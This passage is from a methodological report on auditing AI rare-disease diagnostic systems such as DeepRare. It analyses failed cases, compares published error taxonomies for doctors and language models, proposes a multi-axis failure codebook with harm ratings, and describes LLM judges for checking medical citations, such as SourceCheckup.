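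A scoring system published in *Diagnosis and management of Cornelia de Lange syndrome* (Kline, Moss and colleagues, 2018) makes it possible to check how good the prediction was. It gives two points for each cardinal feature and one for each suggestive feature. A score of at least 11, with three or more cardinal features, indicates the classic syndrome. A score of 9 or 10, with at least two cardinal features, indicates a non-classic form. Patients who score 4 to 8, with at least one cardinal feature, should have a genetic test.

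| Finding in the record | Points |
|---|---|
| Thick eyebrows that meet in the middle | 2 |
| Short, upturned nose | 2 |
| Delayed development | 1 |
| Poor growth before birth | 1 |
| Small head | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** |

A score of 7 justifies a genetic test for the syndrome but isn't enough to diagnose it. The true score could be higher, because the record lists only findings that were present, so an unlisted finding may have been absent or just not written down. An unrecorded thin upper lip, for example, would add two points. A low score doesn't rule the syndrome out either. Kline and colleagues found scores as low as 2 among patients with the syndrome and a variant in SMC1A, one of its seven known genes.

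The record also lists a short philtrum (the groove between the nose and the upper lip), which counts against Cornelia de Lange syndrome because a long or smooth philtrum is a cardinal feature of the syndrome. DeepRare's explanation omits this finding and describes the match as strong. The syndrome was a reasonable suspicion, but the explanation overstated the evidence for it, so this case is also partly a weighing error.

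The reviewers describe the two disorders as strikingly similar in appearance, which may be true of this patient but isn't true of CTCF-related disorder in general. In *CTCF-Related Disorder*, Valverde de Morales, Wang and colleagues (2024) count 107 patients in the literature. They found no recognizable facial pattern among people with the condition, and only about a quarter have a small head. They state that doctors can't diagnose the disorder from its features, so it is hard to see how anyone could have named it from this patient's findings.

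DeepRare's other suggestions did little to widen the search. Smith–Lemli–Opitz, Rubinstein–Taybi and Coffin–Siris syndromes ranked second, third and fifth. The review *Advancing the Clinical and Molecular Understanding of Cornelia de Lange Syndrome* lists all three among the usual alternatives to Cornelia de Lange syndrome. They would be useful if the first guess was nearly right, but less so for a patient with something else.

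The harm the wrong answer could do depends on the next test. Valverde de Morales and colleagues suggest that testing may begin with exome or genome sequencing, which reads all or most of the patient's genes and would probably find the CTCF variant. A clinician who trusted DeepRare's answer and tested only the seven known Cornelia de Lange genes would miss that variant.

### A kidney disease taken for a symptom

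Focal segmental glomerulosclerosis (FSGS) is scarring in parts of some of the kidney's filters, which pathologists identify in a biopsy. It has several causes, including gene variants and other diseases. In this case, FSGS was both the confirmed diagnosis and the first of the 20 findings in the input. DeepRare's first suggestion was CREST syndrome, a form of systemic sclerosis, which hardens the skin and can damage internal organs. Its next suggestions were sarcoidosis, polyarteritis nodosa, familial Mediterranean fever and Alport syndrome. The reviewers said the system had treated FSGS as "just one symptom among many" and given too much weight to secondary signs of inflammation.

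A program that repeated the first finding would have got this case right. But looking for an underlying disease wasn't unreasonable, because doctors who find this scarring also look for its cause. Alport syndrome, DeepRare's fifth suggestion, can produce this scarring.

The confirmed diagnosis lists nine numbered types of FSGS, though a patient would normally have only one. Software probably matched a general entry for FSGS in the patient's record to every disease of that name in a database. If so, it's possible that nobody had established the cause of this patient's scarring, and the case mainly tests whether a system will repeat a term from its input.

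CREST syndrome was still a poor answer. Its explanation lists Raynaud phenomenon (fingers that turn pale in the cold) and telangiectasia (small widened blood vessels) as supporting evidence, but neither is in the patient's record. This error is arguably worse than the one in the reviewers' comment, because a clinician who relied on the explanation would believe that the patient had two classic signs of the disease.

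### A mitochondrial disease taken for methylmalonic acidemia

One patient had mitochondrial complex IV deficiency, an inherited defect in the last of the enzyme complexes that mitochondria use to produce energy from oxygen. The patient's record contains only five findings: seizures, delayed motor development, weak muscle tone, death in infancy and dicarboxylic aciduria, an excess of certain acids in the urine. DeepRare's first suggestion was methylmalonic acidemia. The reviewers attributed the error to the model having "over-weighted" the urine finding, which was a secondary effect of the true disease.

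This explains the bottom of DeepRare's list better than the top. The third, fourth and fifth suggestions are disorders in which the body can't break down fats properly, and they typically cause dicarboxylic aciduria. Methylmalonic acidemia is characterized by a different acid, and DeepRare's explanation lists dicarboxylic aciduria only as something that "may be present". The explanation then matches the disease to the patient's "organic acid abnormalities", a vaguer term that makes the poor fit harder to notice.

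The explanation also treats missing findings inconsistently. It rates all three fat disorders as less likely partly because the record doesn't mention low blood sugar. The record also doesn't mention acidosis, high ammonia or methylmalonic acid, but the explanation doesn't count their absence against methylmalonic acidemia. Under the same standard for every disease, methylmalonic acidemia might not have come first.

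Even so, a specialist might not have done much better with these five findings, which many metabolic diseases share. The case could reasonably count as a mimic.

### Categories that overlap

The scheme mixes two kinds of category. Weighing, factual and linking errors are faults in how the system reached its answer, while "phenotypic mimic" and "etiologically associated diagnosis" describe how that answer relates to the correct diagnosis. A single case can easily fit one category of each kind.

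The supplement contains five failed cases. It doesn't give their labels, but the reviewers' comments suggest what they are. All five cases also fit at least one other category.

| Confirmed diagnosis | Label suggested by the comment | Other labels that fit |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF-related disorder | Mimic | Weighing error: the explanation ignores the short philtrum. |
| FSGS | Weighing error | Factual error: two of the supporting signs are not in the record. |
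| Complex IV deficiency | Weighing error | Mimic: the findings fit many metabolic diseases. |
| CPS1 deficiency | Mimic | Etiologically associated: DeepRare chose another urea cycle disorder. Linking error: some citations point to entries on the wrong disease. |
| Hypophosphatasia | Weighing error | Linking error: the references have nothing to do with the patient. |

Each case got only one label, so the specialists had to choose between describing the reasoning process and describing how the wrong diagnosis related to the correct one. The preprint gives no rule for choosing. The specialists labeled the process in 92 cases and the relation to the correct diagnosis in the other 108. The counts therefore don't show how often the reasoning was sound in those 108 cases, or how close the wrong diagnosis was to the correct one in the other 92.

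For the same reason, the 2.5% for factual errors is the share of cases in which the specialists considered a factual error the main fault. The share of outputs that contain one could be much higher. Factual errors account for 5.4% of the 92 cases with a process label, but a case labelled "weighing error" could also contain a false statement, as the FSGS case seems to. The labels could also undercount linking errors. These appear in two of the five printed outputs, but the researchers chose those outputs as examples, so they can't be used to estimate how common linking errors are.

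### Failures that the input made unavoidable

Zhao and colleagues define a mimic as a disease that DeepRare can't distinguish from the true one "based on HPO terms alone", that is, from the standardized list of findings. If nobody else could distinguish them from that list either, the failure reflects a limit of the input, not a system error. If all 77 mimics were left out, weighing errors would make up two thirds of the remaining 123 failures.

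Other results in the preprint suggest that DeepRare's input often contained too little information. Adding genetic data raised its Recall@1 from 39.9% to 69.1% for 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital, and from 33.3% to 63.6% for 162 patients at a children's hospital in Hunan. In another test, the researchers dropped 37 of 200 Xinhua cases because physicians thought the outpatient notes had too little information for a reasonable diagnosis. Five experienced physicians then worked on the remaining 163 from the same findings as DeepRare, suggesting up to five diagnoses per case. On average, their suggestions included the confirmed diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 78.5% for DeepRare.

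However, not every mimic is excusable, because a system that can't tell two diseases apart can still include both in its list of five. DeepRare could have listed CPS1 deficiency alongside OTC deficiency, its closest rival, and a metabolic specialist would probably expect that. The CTCF disorder is different because hundreds of genetic conditions cause delayed development, and no list of five could cover them. Researchers could distinguish these situations by giving the same findings to several specialists who don't know the answer. If none of them lists the true disease, the input probably caused the error.

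The scheme also has no category for faulty data. For MIMIC-IV-Rare and Xinhua, software turned doctors' notes into standardized findings before DeepRare made its diagnosis. Physicians checked this step on 366 clinical records and judged the result incorrect for 13.1%. In one case the software inferred sepsis from the phrase "autoinflammatory syndrome", and in another it dropped the word "recurrent" from a description of low blood sugar. A specialist who saw only the standardized findings couldn't notice such a mistake and would have to attribute the wrong diagnosis to the reasoning or the similarity of the diseases.

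The confirmed diagnosis can be wrong or incomplete too, as the FSGS case suggests. This is a particular concern for MIMIC-IV-Rare, which probably supplied the most cases. Its confirmed diagnoses are rare diseases that GPT-4o picked out from billing-style diagnosis codes. A patient in hospital for one illness may also have a code for another, so the findings in the discharge summary might have little to do with the rare disease DeepRare was supposed to name.

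### Whether the system's knowledge and retrieval are robust

The specialists seldom saw factual or linking errors (false statements or misused sources) as the main reason for a wrong diagnosis. Even allowing for chance, the two types together probably account for less than 10% of complete misses under this scheme. Zhao and colleagues conclude from these low counts that DeepRare's "core knowledge and retrieval capabilities" are robust, which is a broader claim than the counts support.

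The claim about knowledge is doubtful because many weighing errors may be gaps in knowledge. On hypophosphatasia, the reviewers write that DeepRare "failed to recognize" how specific the abnormal blood result was for that disease. Knowing which findings are specific is a large part of medical knowledge. The same applies to dicarboxylic aciduria, where avoiding the error required knowing that the finding can be secondary. An easy test would be to ask the underlying model, in a separate prompt, what the decisive finding usually indicates. If it answers correctly, it had the knowledge and failed to apply it. If not, the case should be counted as a knowledge failure instead of one of the 82 weighing errors.

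The evidence on retrieval is even weaker. A linking error concerns information the system has already found, and there is no category for a search that missed the right disease. None of the references in the five printed failures is specifically about the confirmed diagnosis. The searches may still have found relevant sources, since the final list should include only those the explanation cites. But the system may also never have seen a page on the CTCF disorder or complex IV deficiency. If so, the specialists would have had to classify a retrieval failure as another type of error.

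One of the researchers' experiments gives some reason to think that missing material matters. They tested DeepRare on about 150 Xinhua patients whose diseases were absent from its bank of earlier cases. Recall@5 was 54%, compared with 74% for all 975 Xinhua patients. Much of this drop came from the diseases being harder, because the language model alone also did worse on these patients, scoring 44% compared with 59% for the full group. DeepRare's drop was about five points larger, perhaps because it had no matching cases to retrieve, but with so few patients the difference could also be chance.

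Someone could largely settle the question by checking the system's logs to see whether the documents retrieved for each of the 200 failures named the confirmed disease. If the disease was named in most cases, retrieval worked and the model failed to use the documents. If it was usually missing, better searching might prevent more wrong diagnoses than any change to how the model weighs findings.

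## Designing a set of failure categories and applying it

DeepRare's five categories mix faults in the reasoning with descriptions of the wrong answer, so a team planning its own classification shouldn't copy them unchanged. The team can also build on other work, since doctors have classified their own diagnostic errors for decades and researchers have proposed at least ten schemes for language models since the start of 2025.

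### Schemes for doctors' errors

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Mark Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors by internists, using medical records and, where possible, interviews. They classed the causes as no-fault (such as a very unusual presentation), system-related or cognitive. The blog post *Medical errors and role of premature closure* (2005) lists three kinds of cognitive error: faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis.

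Seven of the 100 cases involved only no-fault factors. In the other 93, the researchers counted 548 contributing factors, or about six per case, and 46 cases had both system-related and cognitive causes. The most common cause was premature closure, while faulty knowledge was uncommon. A scheme that allows only one label per case will therefore lose most of the factors the reviewers found.

The Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) taxonomy classifies errors by where they occur in the diagnostic process. In *Diagnosing Diagnosis Errors*, Schiff, Kim and colleagues divide that process into seven stages and list possible errors for each: access to care, history, physical examination, tests, assessment, referral and follow-up. During assessment, for example, a doctor may never consider the right disease or give too much weight to a competing one.

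Schiff and colleagues also separate process errors, wrong diagnoses and harm, because any of them can occur without the others. If a laboratory switches two blood samples, that is a process error even if both patients get the right diagnosis. A prostate cancer that doctors discover only at autopsy is a missed diagnosis, but it may have involved no error and no harm. This separation applies unchanged to AI, and so does their question about how good the assessment was given the evidence available at the time, which guards against hindsight bias.

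The stages carry over less well. A system that receives a finished list of findings doesn't take a history, examine the patient or order tests, so nearly all its errors would fall under "assessment", and developers would learn very little from that label. The testing stage does apply to systems that request results one at a time, like the models Braitsch and colleagues tested on blood cancer cases. DEER also has no category for some things that only software does, such as converting notes into standard terms, retrieving documents and writing a reference list.

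Researchers have adapted such schemes before. *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, a study of patients under investigation for COVID-19, added faults specific to the pandemic, such as missing a complication because staff were keeping their distance. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists and psychologists adapted radiology's error categories to AI models reading single images, dropping those that couldn't apply, including poor communication between doctors.

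Category names borrowed from psychology need more care. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, point out that a shared label such as "anchoring" may hide different mechanisms. A doctor who anchors fixates on a first impression, while a model may appear to do the same because of the content and order of its prompt. Advice to pause and reconsider might help the doctor, whereas the model might need its input in a different order. A codebook is safer if it describes what reviewers can see, such as an explanation that omits a contrary finding.

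### Schemes for language models

One of the largest sets of hand-sorted errors comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*. They gave 67 difficult cases with digestive symptoms to seven models, four times each. In 928 of the 1,876 answers, no suggested diagnosis was right or even a useful lead. Two senior gastroenterologists sorted these answers into five groups: missing knowledge, ignored clues, misinterpreted clues, inadequate reasoning and refusal to answer. They initially disagreed on 77 answers (kappa 0.859).

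Missing knowledge accounted for 32.3% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's errors and 19.3% of GPT-3.5's, but only 4.2% of GPT-4o's. The two most accurate models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no such errors. Most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors came from misinterpreting clues (54.7%) or ignoring them (39.1%).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model, ignored a key clue in about 25 of its 268 answers, compared with about 116 for GPT-3.5. Ignored and misread clues make up nearly all of Claude's errors because it made few errors of other kinds, so their large share doesn't show that stronger models overlook more. Claude's 64 wrong answers also include repeated attempts at the same cases and could come from as few as 19 patients.

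Five of the physicians in the study classified 224 of their own errors and attributed 64.3% to missing knowledge. Yang, Li and colleagues take the contrast with the models as a sign that models could fill gaps in doctors' knowledge. This is plausible, since the doctors attributed a larger share of their errors to missing knowledge for diseases outside their specialty (72.4%) than within it (49.4%). But the comparison is unfair to the doctors, because they could recognize what they hadn't known, while reviewers of a model have only its text. If a model lacks the information that a finding points to a certain disease, its text will probably omit the finding, and the reviewers will see an ignored clue. Graber and colleagues, who also reviewed errors that weren't their own, rarely attributed them to gaps in doctors' knowledge either.

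These models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them searched for sources. A system that retrieves documents needs a category for failed searches, which Sorka, Gorenshtein and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent approach to neurological clinical reasoning*, provide. Their system divided the work on 305 neurology exam questions among five programs, including one that searched a textbook and one that checked the answer. With the model o1, it answered 94.6% correctly. The researchers divided the remaining errors into retrieval failures, where the search didn't find the relevant passage, and four kinds of reasoning failure:

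- The system ignored a retrieved passage that contained the answer.
- It built an elaborate explanation when a simple clinical pattern fitted.
- It forced findings from separate conditions into one diagnosis.
- It didn't recognize that a passage described the patient's condition in different words.

The researchers don't say how many errors were of each kind, and there were only about 16 in total. They report that the checking program couldn't detect a missing passage, because it checked only whether the reasoning fitted the evidence it had. It also often passed faulty reasoning, apparently because, like the answering program, it was biased towards coherent explanations. In many of the remaining errors, the official answer was open to dispute.

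It is hard to label failures consistently, even with a handful of cases. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) examined the seven questions that DeepSeek R1 got wrong out of 100 from a medical exam. Four were about treatment, and the model had recognized the condition in all four. One physician on the team reviewed the medical reasoning, and the other two researchers analysed cognitive errors.

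Moëll and colleagues describe some of their seven cases in conflicting ways. One patient had flushing from niacin, a cholesterol drug. According to one passage, the model correctly identified the drug as the cause but chose the wrong response. According to another, it attributed the flushing to rare tumours. They label the error "overinvestigation", although the model's wrong answer was to change the drug. In the case of a newborn with vomiting, they label the error "anchoring bias", but also report that the model's reasoning reached the right answer and its output gave a different one. A remedy for anchoring wouldn't fix that mismatch, but a program that compared the final answer with the reasoning might.

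*MentalSeek-Dx* (2026), a study of psychiatric diagnosis, has separate categories for faults in the output, such as an answer without reasoning, a list with no clear first choice, and a spelling error that prevents a match with the correct diagnosis.

Braitsch and colleagues' study, from July 2026, used newer models and a more detailed scheme with five cognitive biases (anchoring, confirmation bias, premature closure, availability bias and search satisficing, which means ending the search after one plausible explanation) and three process errors (invented information, contradictions and overlong lists of diagnoses). A language model assigned the labels, judging each error on the information available at that point. It found 93 errors in 89 (8.8%) of 1,008 pieces of reasoning. Yet in the first round of cases, 17.0% of diagnoses were completely wrong and another 34.3% were only partly right.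 The error and accuracy figures cover different sets of models, but the scheme evidently left many wrong answers unexplained, partly because it excluded missed findings and incomplete testing, which the researchers measured in other ways.

The boundaries between categories also seem to have shifted during the work. The methods section lists premature closure and search satisficing as cognitive biases. In the results section, these two and anchoring are the most common errors, yet anchoring is the most frequent cognitive bias and process errors outnumber biases. Premature closure and search satisficing must therefore have been counted as process errors.

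Models that read images need further categories. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) treat perception errors and visual hallucinations as separate categories. They also include failures to combine information, faulty links between findings and diseases, and premature closure. For *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists classified 100 wrong answers and attributed 51% to reasoning, 27% to perception, 13% to visual hallucination and 9% to missing knowledge.

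Some failures are visible only across many cases. Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies in *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* and rated them all at high risk of bias. In one study, a model identified every patient with epilepsy but correctly ruled it out in only 26.7% of those without it. In another, GPT-4 recommended a clot-dissolving drug too readily in 11 of 105 stroke cases. Reviewers reading one output at a time would see 11 separate mistakes, so the team also has to check whether errors across cases go in the same direction.

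### How the schemes map onto one another

The table gives the closest label in five schemes for the same six faults. The matches are approximate because some published definitions are only a phrase long.

| What happened | DEER (Schiff and colleagues) | Yang, Li and colleagues | Sorka and colleagues | Braitsch and colleagues | DeepRare study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ordered the decisive test | Needed test not ordered | None | None | Excluded | Phenotypic mimic |
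| The search missed the relevant source | None | None | Retrieval failure | None | None |
| The model had the decisive fact but didn't use it | Failure in weighing a finding | Ignored clue | Ignored evidence | Excluded, or anchoring | Weighing error |
| The model misunderstood a finding | Misinterpreted finding | Misinterpreted clue | Pattern mismatching | None | Factual or weighing error |
| The model settled on the first plausible disease | Right diagnosis not considered | Inadequate reasoning | Elaborate explanation | Premature closure or search satisficing | Weighing error or mimic |
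| The explanation includes a sign the patient doesn't have | Inaccurate finding | Counted separately | None | Invented information | Factual error |

For the patient with hypophosphatasia, DeepRare gave a common antibody more weight than a much more telling blood result. In DeepRare's scheme, this is a weighing error. Under DEER, it would be too much weight on a competing diagnosis. The gastroenterologists might have called it a misinterpreted clue or missing knowledge, and under Braitsch and colleagues' scheme it would suggest anchoring.

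Conclusions about a model's knowledge depend especially on how failures are categorized. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a language model sorted 738 failures into inappropriate hypotheses (348), premature closure (291), inadequate investigations (90) and coding errors (9). The researchers treat poor choice of investigations as a limit of knowledge. Braitsch and colleagues treat the same fault as a failure to seek information, which they contrast with a lack of knowledge. Percentages from different schemes therefore can't be compared, even if the labels sound alike.

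### Writing the codebook

A codebook contains the definitions, examples and decision rules for the categories. Before writing it, the team has to decide what each label will apply to. For most audits, this should be one output for one patient. If the team runs each case several times, it should classify one run chosen at random and report separately how often the others failed. Otherwise, a few cases that fail repeatedly could dominate the results. The team should also set aside and count cases where the confirmed diagnosis is doubtful.

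Each output then gets an entry on four separate axes:

| Axis | Question | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What went wrong on the way to the diagnosis? | One main cause and any contributing causes |
| Evidence fault | What is wrong with the references? | None, fabricated, misattributed, unsupported or circular; more than one can apply |
| Relation to the confirmed diagnosis | How far off was the answer? | Too broad or too narrow, look-alike, causally related, unrelated |
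| Possible harm | What could happen if a clinician acted on it? | Low, moderate or high |

Yang, Li and colleagues' results support keeping the evidence separate from the cause. They found invented details, such as symptoms or test results, in 685 of the 1,876 answers. For six of the seven models, invented details were not significantly linked to wrong answers.

Here is a possible set of causes, in roughly the order in which they arise:

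| Cause | Use it when | Borderline example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty input | The input differs from the patient's record in a way that matters. | The input omits "recurrent" before "low blood sugar". Use this only if the word would change the likely diagnoses. |
| Not answerable from the input | Specialists given the same input don't list the confirmed diagnosis. | One specialist out of three lists it. Choose another cause. |
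| Search failure | No retrieved document describes the confirmed diagnosis. | A document names the disease in a long list but doesn't describe it. This is still a search failure. |
| Finding not used | The explanation leaves out a finding that favours the confirmed diagnosis. | The explanation repeats the finding in its summary but never uses it. This still counts. |
| Finding misjudged | The explanation uses the finding but gets its meaning or weight wrong. | The explanation dismisses a decisive result as nonspecific. This is misjudged, not unused. |
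| Rival not considered | The explanation handles the findings properly but overlooks a disease that fits them as well. | The explanation names the rival but gives no reason against it. This still counts. |
| Output fault | The reasoning favours one diagnosis and the output gives another. | The output uses a synonym. This is a matching error by the evaluators. |
| Unclear | None of the above fits. | Two causes fit equally well. Apply the rule for the main cause instead. |

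The category "not answerable from the input" replaces "no fault", a term Schiff and colleagues advise against because it implies that somebody is to blame for the other errors. Reviewers should still record any other faults in outputs in this category, since the stated reasons can be bad even when nobody could have made the diagnosis from the input.

The list has no category for missing knowledge, because reviewers can't see it in the text. They can test for it with a separate prompt about the finding and record the result.

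When several causes apply, the main one should be the earliest in the table whose correction would probably have put the confirmed diagnosis on the list. Researchers who apply DEER to doctors have to settle this by discussion. *Diagnostic Errors in Initial Misdiagnosis of Foreign Body Aspiration in Children*, a study from a Chinese hospital, calls the tool subjective and describes how the researchers discussed which category was primary. When software made the diagnosis, the team can correct the suspected fault and run the case again.

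#### Rating the harm

Moëll and colleagues rate an error as high risk if it could threaten life or limb within hours or days, moderate if it could cause appreciable illness more slowly, and low if it would do little immediate harm. Braitsch and colleagues use four levels. Their model rated 27 errors as low, 56 as medium, 10 as high and none as critical.

A scale based on speed can underrate slow but permanent damage. Moëll and colleagues also rated one missed vasculitis as low risk, even though the harms they list for it include a fatal lung haemorrhage. They apparently did so because the patient in the exam question had already died. An audit should rate the harm an error would cause a living patient, and treat death or permanent disability as high risk however long it takes to occur.

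The danger of an error also depends on whether a clinician would notice it. Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, so that the hospital can count the cases where both are wrong. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5%, or 0.71%, of cases. The rate in the example is about twice that, so the clinician would catch fewer of the model's errors than the separate error rates suggest. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a count.

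### Testing and freezing the codebook

The team should try the codebook on about 30 failures outside the main sample. At least two reviewers label every case independently, using the same records and logs. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a 2026 study that used DEER, two internists trained on five patients, which is enough to learn the form but too few to find where its definitions overlap.

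The team should measure agreement separately for each axis, because reviewers may agree on harm and disagree on cause. If they choose the same main cause in 24 of 30 cases, the raw agreement is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. At this stage, the percentage matters less than which categories they confuse. If four of the six disagreements are between "finding not used" and "finding misjudged", the distinction needs another example. If clearer definitions don't help, the team can merge the two categories, but this improves agreement by discarding information.

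High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct. The two gastroenterologists with a kappa of 0.859 belonged to a panel of three that had already judged all the diagnoses together, so they probably read the cases in a similar way, and a new pair might agree less. Two reviewers can also agree on a wrong cause if they both infer it from the same misleading explanation.

When two reviewers disagree on a label, each points to the passage that supports their choice. If they still disagree, a third reviewer decides. The internists in the 2026 study took disagreements and any cases they had marked "unsure" to two senior colleagues. The team should keep the original labels and publish how many changed, because a table of only the final labels can make the reviewers seem far more certain than they were.

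After the pilot, the team freezes the codebook by giving it a version number and a date. If a case in the main sample shows that a definition doesn't work, the reviewers can mark the case "unclear" and carry on. If the team decides to change the definition, it has to relabel every earlier case that the change could affect. Otherwise the labels can be inconsistent, as they were in the DeepSeek R1 and blood cancer studies.

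### One case from start to finish

In this invented case, a 19-year-old woman has a tremor, slurred speech, raised liver enzymes, a high level of antibodies in her blood and a very low level of ceruloplasmin, a protein that carries copper. A genetic test confirms Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the liver and brain. The AI suggests five diagnoses, ranking autoimmune hepatitis first and omitting Wilson disease. Its explanation cites three references but doesn't mention the ceruloplasmin.

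The reviewers first check the input, which matches the patient's record. Three specialists who haven't seen the answer all list Wilson disease, so the case is answerable. The system's log shows its search retrieved a page on Wilson disease, which rules out a search failure.

One reviewer then chooses "finding not used" and the other "rival not considered". Both descriptions are accurate. To apply the rule for the main cause, the team runs the case 20 times unchanged and 20 times with the ceruloplasmin result on the first line. Wilson disease appears among the five suggestions in 2 of the original runs and 18 of the altered ones. The team therefore records "finding not used" as the main cause and "rival not considered" as a contributing cause. In a separate prompt, the model correctly answers that very low ceruloplasmin suggests Wilson disease, so missing knowledge does not explain the failure.

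For the references, the reviewers use the judgements from the earlier audit. The first is a sound review of autoimmune hepatitis. The second has a PubMed number that belongs to another article. The third is real but doesn't contain the claim that tremor is common in autoimmune hepatitis. The finished entry looks like this:

| Axis | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Finding not used | The explanation omits the ceruloplasmin, and moving it changed the result. |
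| Contributing cause | Rival not considered | The explanation never compares the two diseases. |
| Evidence fault | Misattributed; unsupported | Reference 2 has the wrong number, and reference 3 lacks the claim. |
| Relation to the confirmed diagnosis | Look-alike | Wilson disease can resemble autoimmune hepatitis. |
| Possible harm | High | Steroids would not remove the copper, and the brain damage could become permanent. |

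On Moëll and colleagues' scale, the harm would probably be moderate, because the damage takes weeks or months. The patient's doctor had written down Wilson disease before seeing the AI's answer, so the hospital would count this as an error by the model alone.

### What each category suggests fixing

| Category | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| Faulty input | Correct the software that converts the notes, or have a clinician check its output. |
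| Not answerable from the input | Have the system name the missing test instead of offering a confident diagnosis. |
| Search failure | Add sources, or search for each finding separately. |
| Finding not used | Require the model to account for every abnormal result. |
| Finding misjudged | Supply data on how common the finding is in each candidate disease. |
| Rival not considered | Use disease profiles that list the usual look-alikes. |
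| Output fault | Compare the final answer with the reasoning automatically. |
| Fabricated or misattributed reference | Check every identifier and title against the original record. |
| Unsupported or circular reference | Have the system quote the supporting passage, and bar its own output as a source. |

How the system's answers relate to the confirmed diagnosis can refine the choice. If most answers are too broad, the system may need to ask for the test that identifies the subtype. The harm rating determines which faults to fix first, so a rare fault that could kill patients may come before a common one that delays the diagnosis of a harmless condition.

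Sorka and colleagues' experiments suggest how much these remedies might help. Access to a neurology textbook raised GPT-4o's score on the board exam from 80.5% to 87.3%, but the already strong o1 improved only from 90.9% to 92.2%. Llama 3.3, a weaker model, rose from 69.5% to 73.4% with the textbook and to 89.2% with the full system, which broke each question into its main findings and searched for each one separately. The full system also added other steps, so the gain can't be attributed to any single step.

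A second model that checks the answer for every category of failure will still miss many errors if it has the same weaknesses as the first. It should at least receive the patient's full list of findings and run its own search, so that it might detect what the first model left out.

A remedy can also make a system worse. When Sorka and colleagues gave the same textbook to Meditron-70B, a model specialized in medicine, its score fell from 52.9% to 41.2%. After any change, the team should rerun both the failures and a sample of the cases the system used to get right, then classify a new set of errors with the same codebook. Testing only on the old failures would make the remedy look better than it is, because the developers chose it to fix those cases.

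## Using language models to extend clinicians' review

Clinicians can't check everything a diagnostic system produces. Ten reviewers checked 180 of DeepRare's outputs, with three reading each one, and probably made more than 4,000 judgements. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent 10 to 60 minutes per systematic review evaluating and fact-checking a language model's answers. If each diagnosis took as long, a hospital whose system made 50 diagnoses a day would need 8 to 50 hours of checking daily, and twice that with a second reader.

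An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It can grade thousands of references in a day, but the audit team has to find out how far to trust its grades.

### Building a judge

A judge is an ordinary language model with a fixed set of instructions. For each judgement, a program adds the material the task requires to the instructions, sends the text to the model and stores the reply.

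| | Checking support | Assigning a failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Material | One claim and the full text of one source | The patient's findings, the confirmed diagnosis, and the system's output and logs |
| Instructions | Definitions of full, partial, none and contradicts | The codebook, with its borderline examples |
| Reply | A grade and the passage behind it | A main cause, any contributing causes, and the passage behind each |
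| Automatic check | The passage appears word for word in the source. | The labels are in the codebook, and the passages appear in the material. |

Because the judge quotes a passage, a program can detect invented evidence, and a clinician can check the short passage much faster than a whole paper. But a grade of "none" comes with no passage, so a clinician has to read the source to confirm it.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes a working prompt for a citation judge. The judge lists every source in a medical answer and checks that each one exists and matches what the answer attributes to it. It returns codes, such as 2A for a fabricated citation and 2E for a wrong identifier, with a short explanation for each faulty source. The codes are easy to count, but the prompt lets the judge verify a reference with a search tool "or knowledge",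 which is a weakness because models recall references poorly.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web search to supply a missing reference for each of 69 passages. In 55.4% of responses, the title the model gave matched no paper in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. A judge model that relies on memory could make the same kind of mistake as the model it is grading. It is safer to have ordinary software check whether references exist, as Topaz and colleagues did, and to give the judge the text of each source.

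A judge of reasoning also needs something to compare the explanation with. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, the judge receives reasoning that experts wrote for each question and checks how many of the experts' steps the model's explanation covers. The judge then relies less on its own medical knowledge, but the method saves less time because experts have to write the reasoning for every case.

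### How SourceCheckup works

SourceCheckup is the best-documented tool for judging medical references. Wu, Wu and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, and *Nature Communications* published the final version in April 2025.

SourceCheckup uses newly generated questions because models may have memorized the answers to existing ones. In the preprint, GPT-4 generated one question from each of 1,200 web pages. Equal numbers of pages came from the Mayo Clinic's website for patients, the physicians' reference work UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where people put medical questions to doctors. A doctor checked 100 of the questions and found that all of them fitted their page and had an answer.

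Each model under test gave a short answer with a list of sources, and GPT-4 split the answer into statements. For example, it split a sentence that gave the frequency of a disease as 28.4% in men and 1.2% in women into two statements. A doctor checked 330 statements and found all of them in the original answers, but GPT-4 had left out six others.

Software then downloaded every source whose link worked, and GPT-4 compared each statement in an answer with each of that answer's downloaded sources. A statement counted as supported if at least one source supported it. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because some models listed their sources at the end of a paragraph, so nobody could tell which source belonged to which statement.

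The rule is too lenient for numbered citations. A clinician who followed the citation for the neurological claim in DeepRare's output on methylmalonic acidemia would find no support, but SourceCheckup might well accept the claim because the OMIM entry in the same list covers most of it. An audit should grade the cited source first, and can then compare the claim with the other sources to see whether one of them would have been a better citation.

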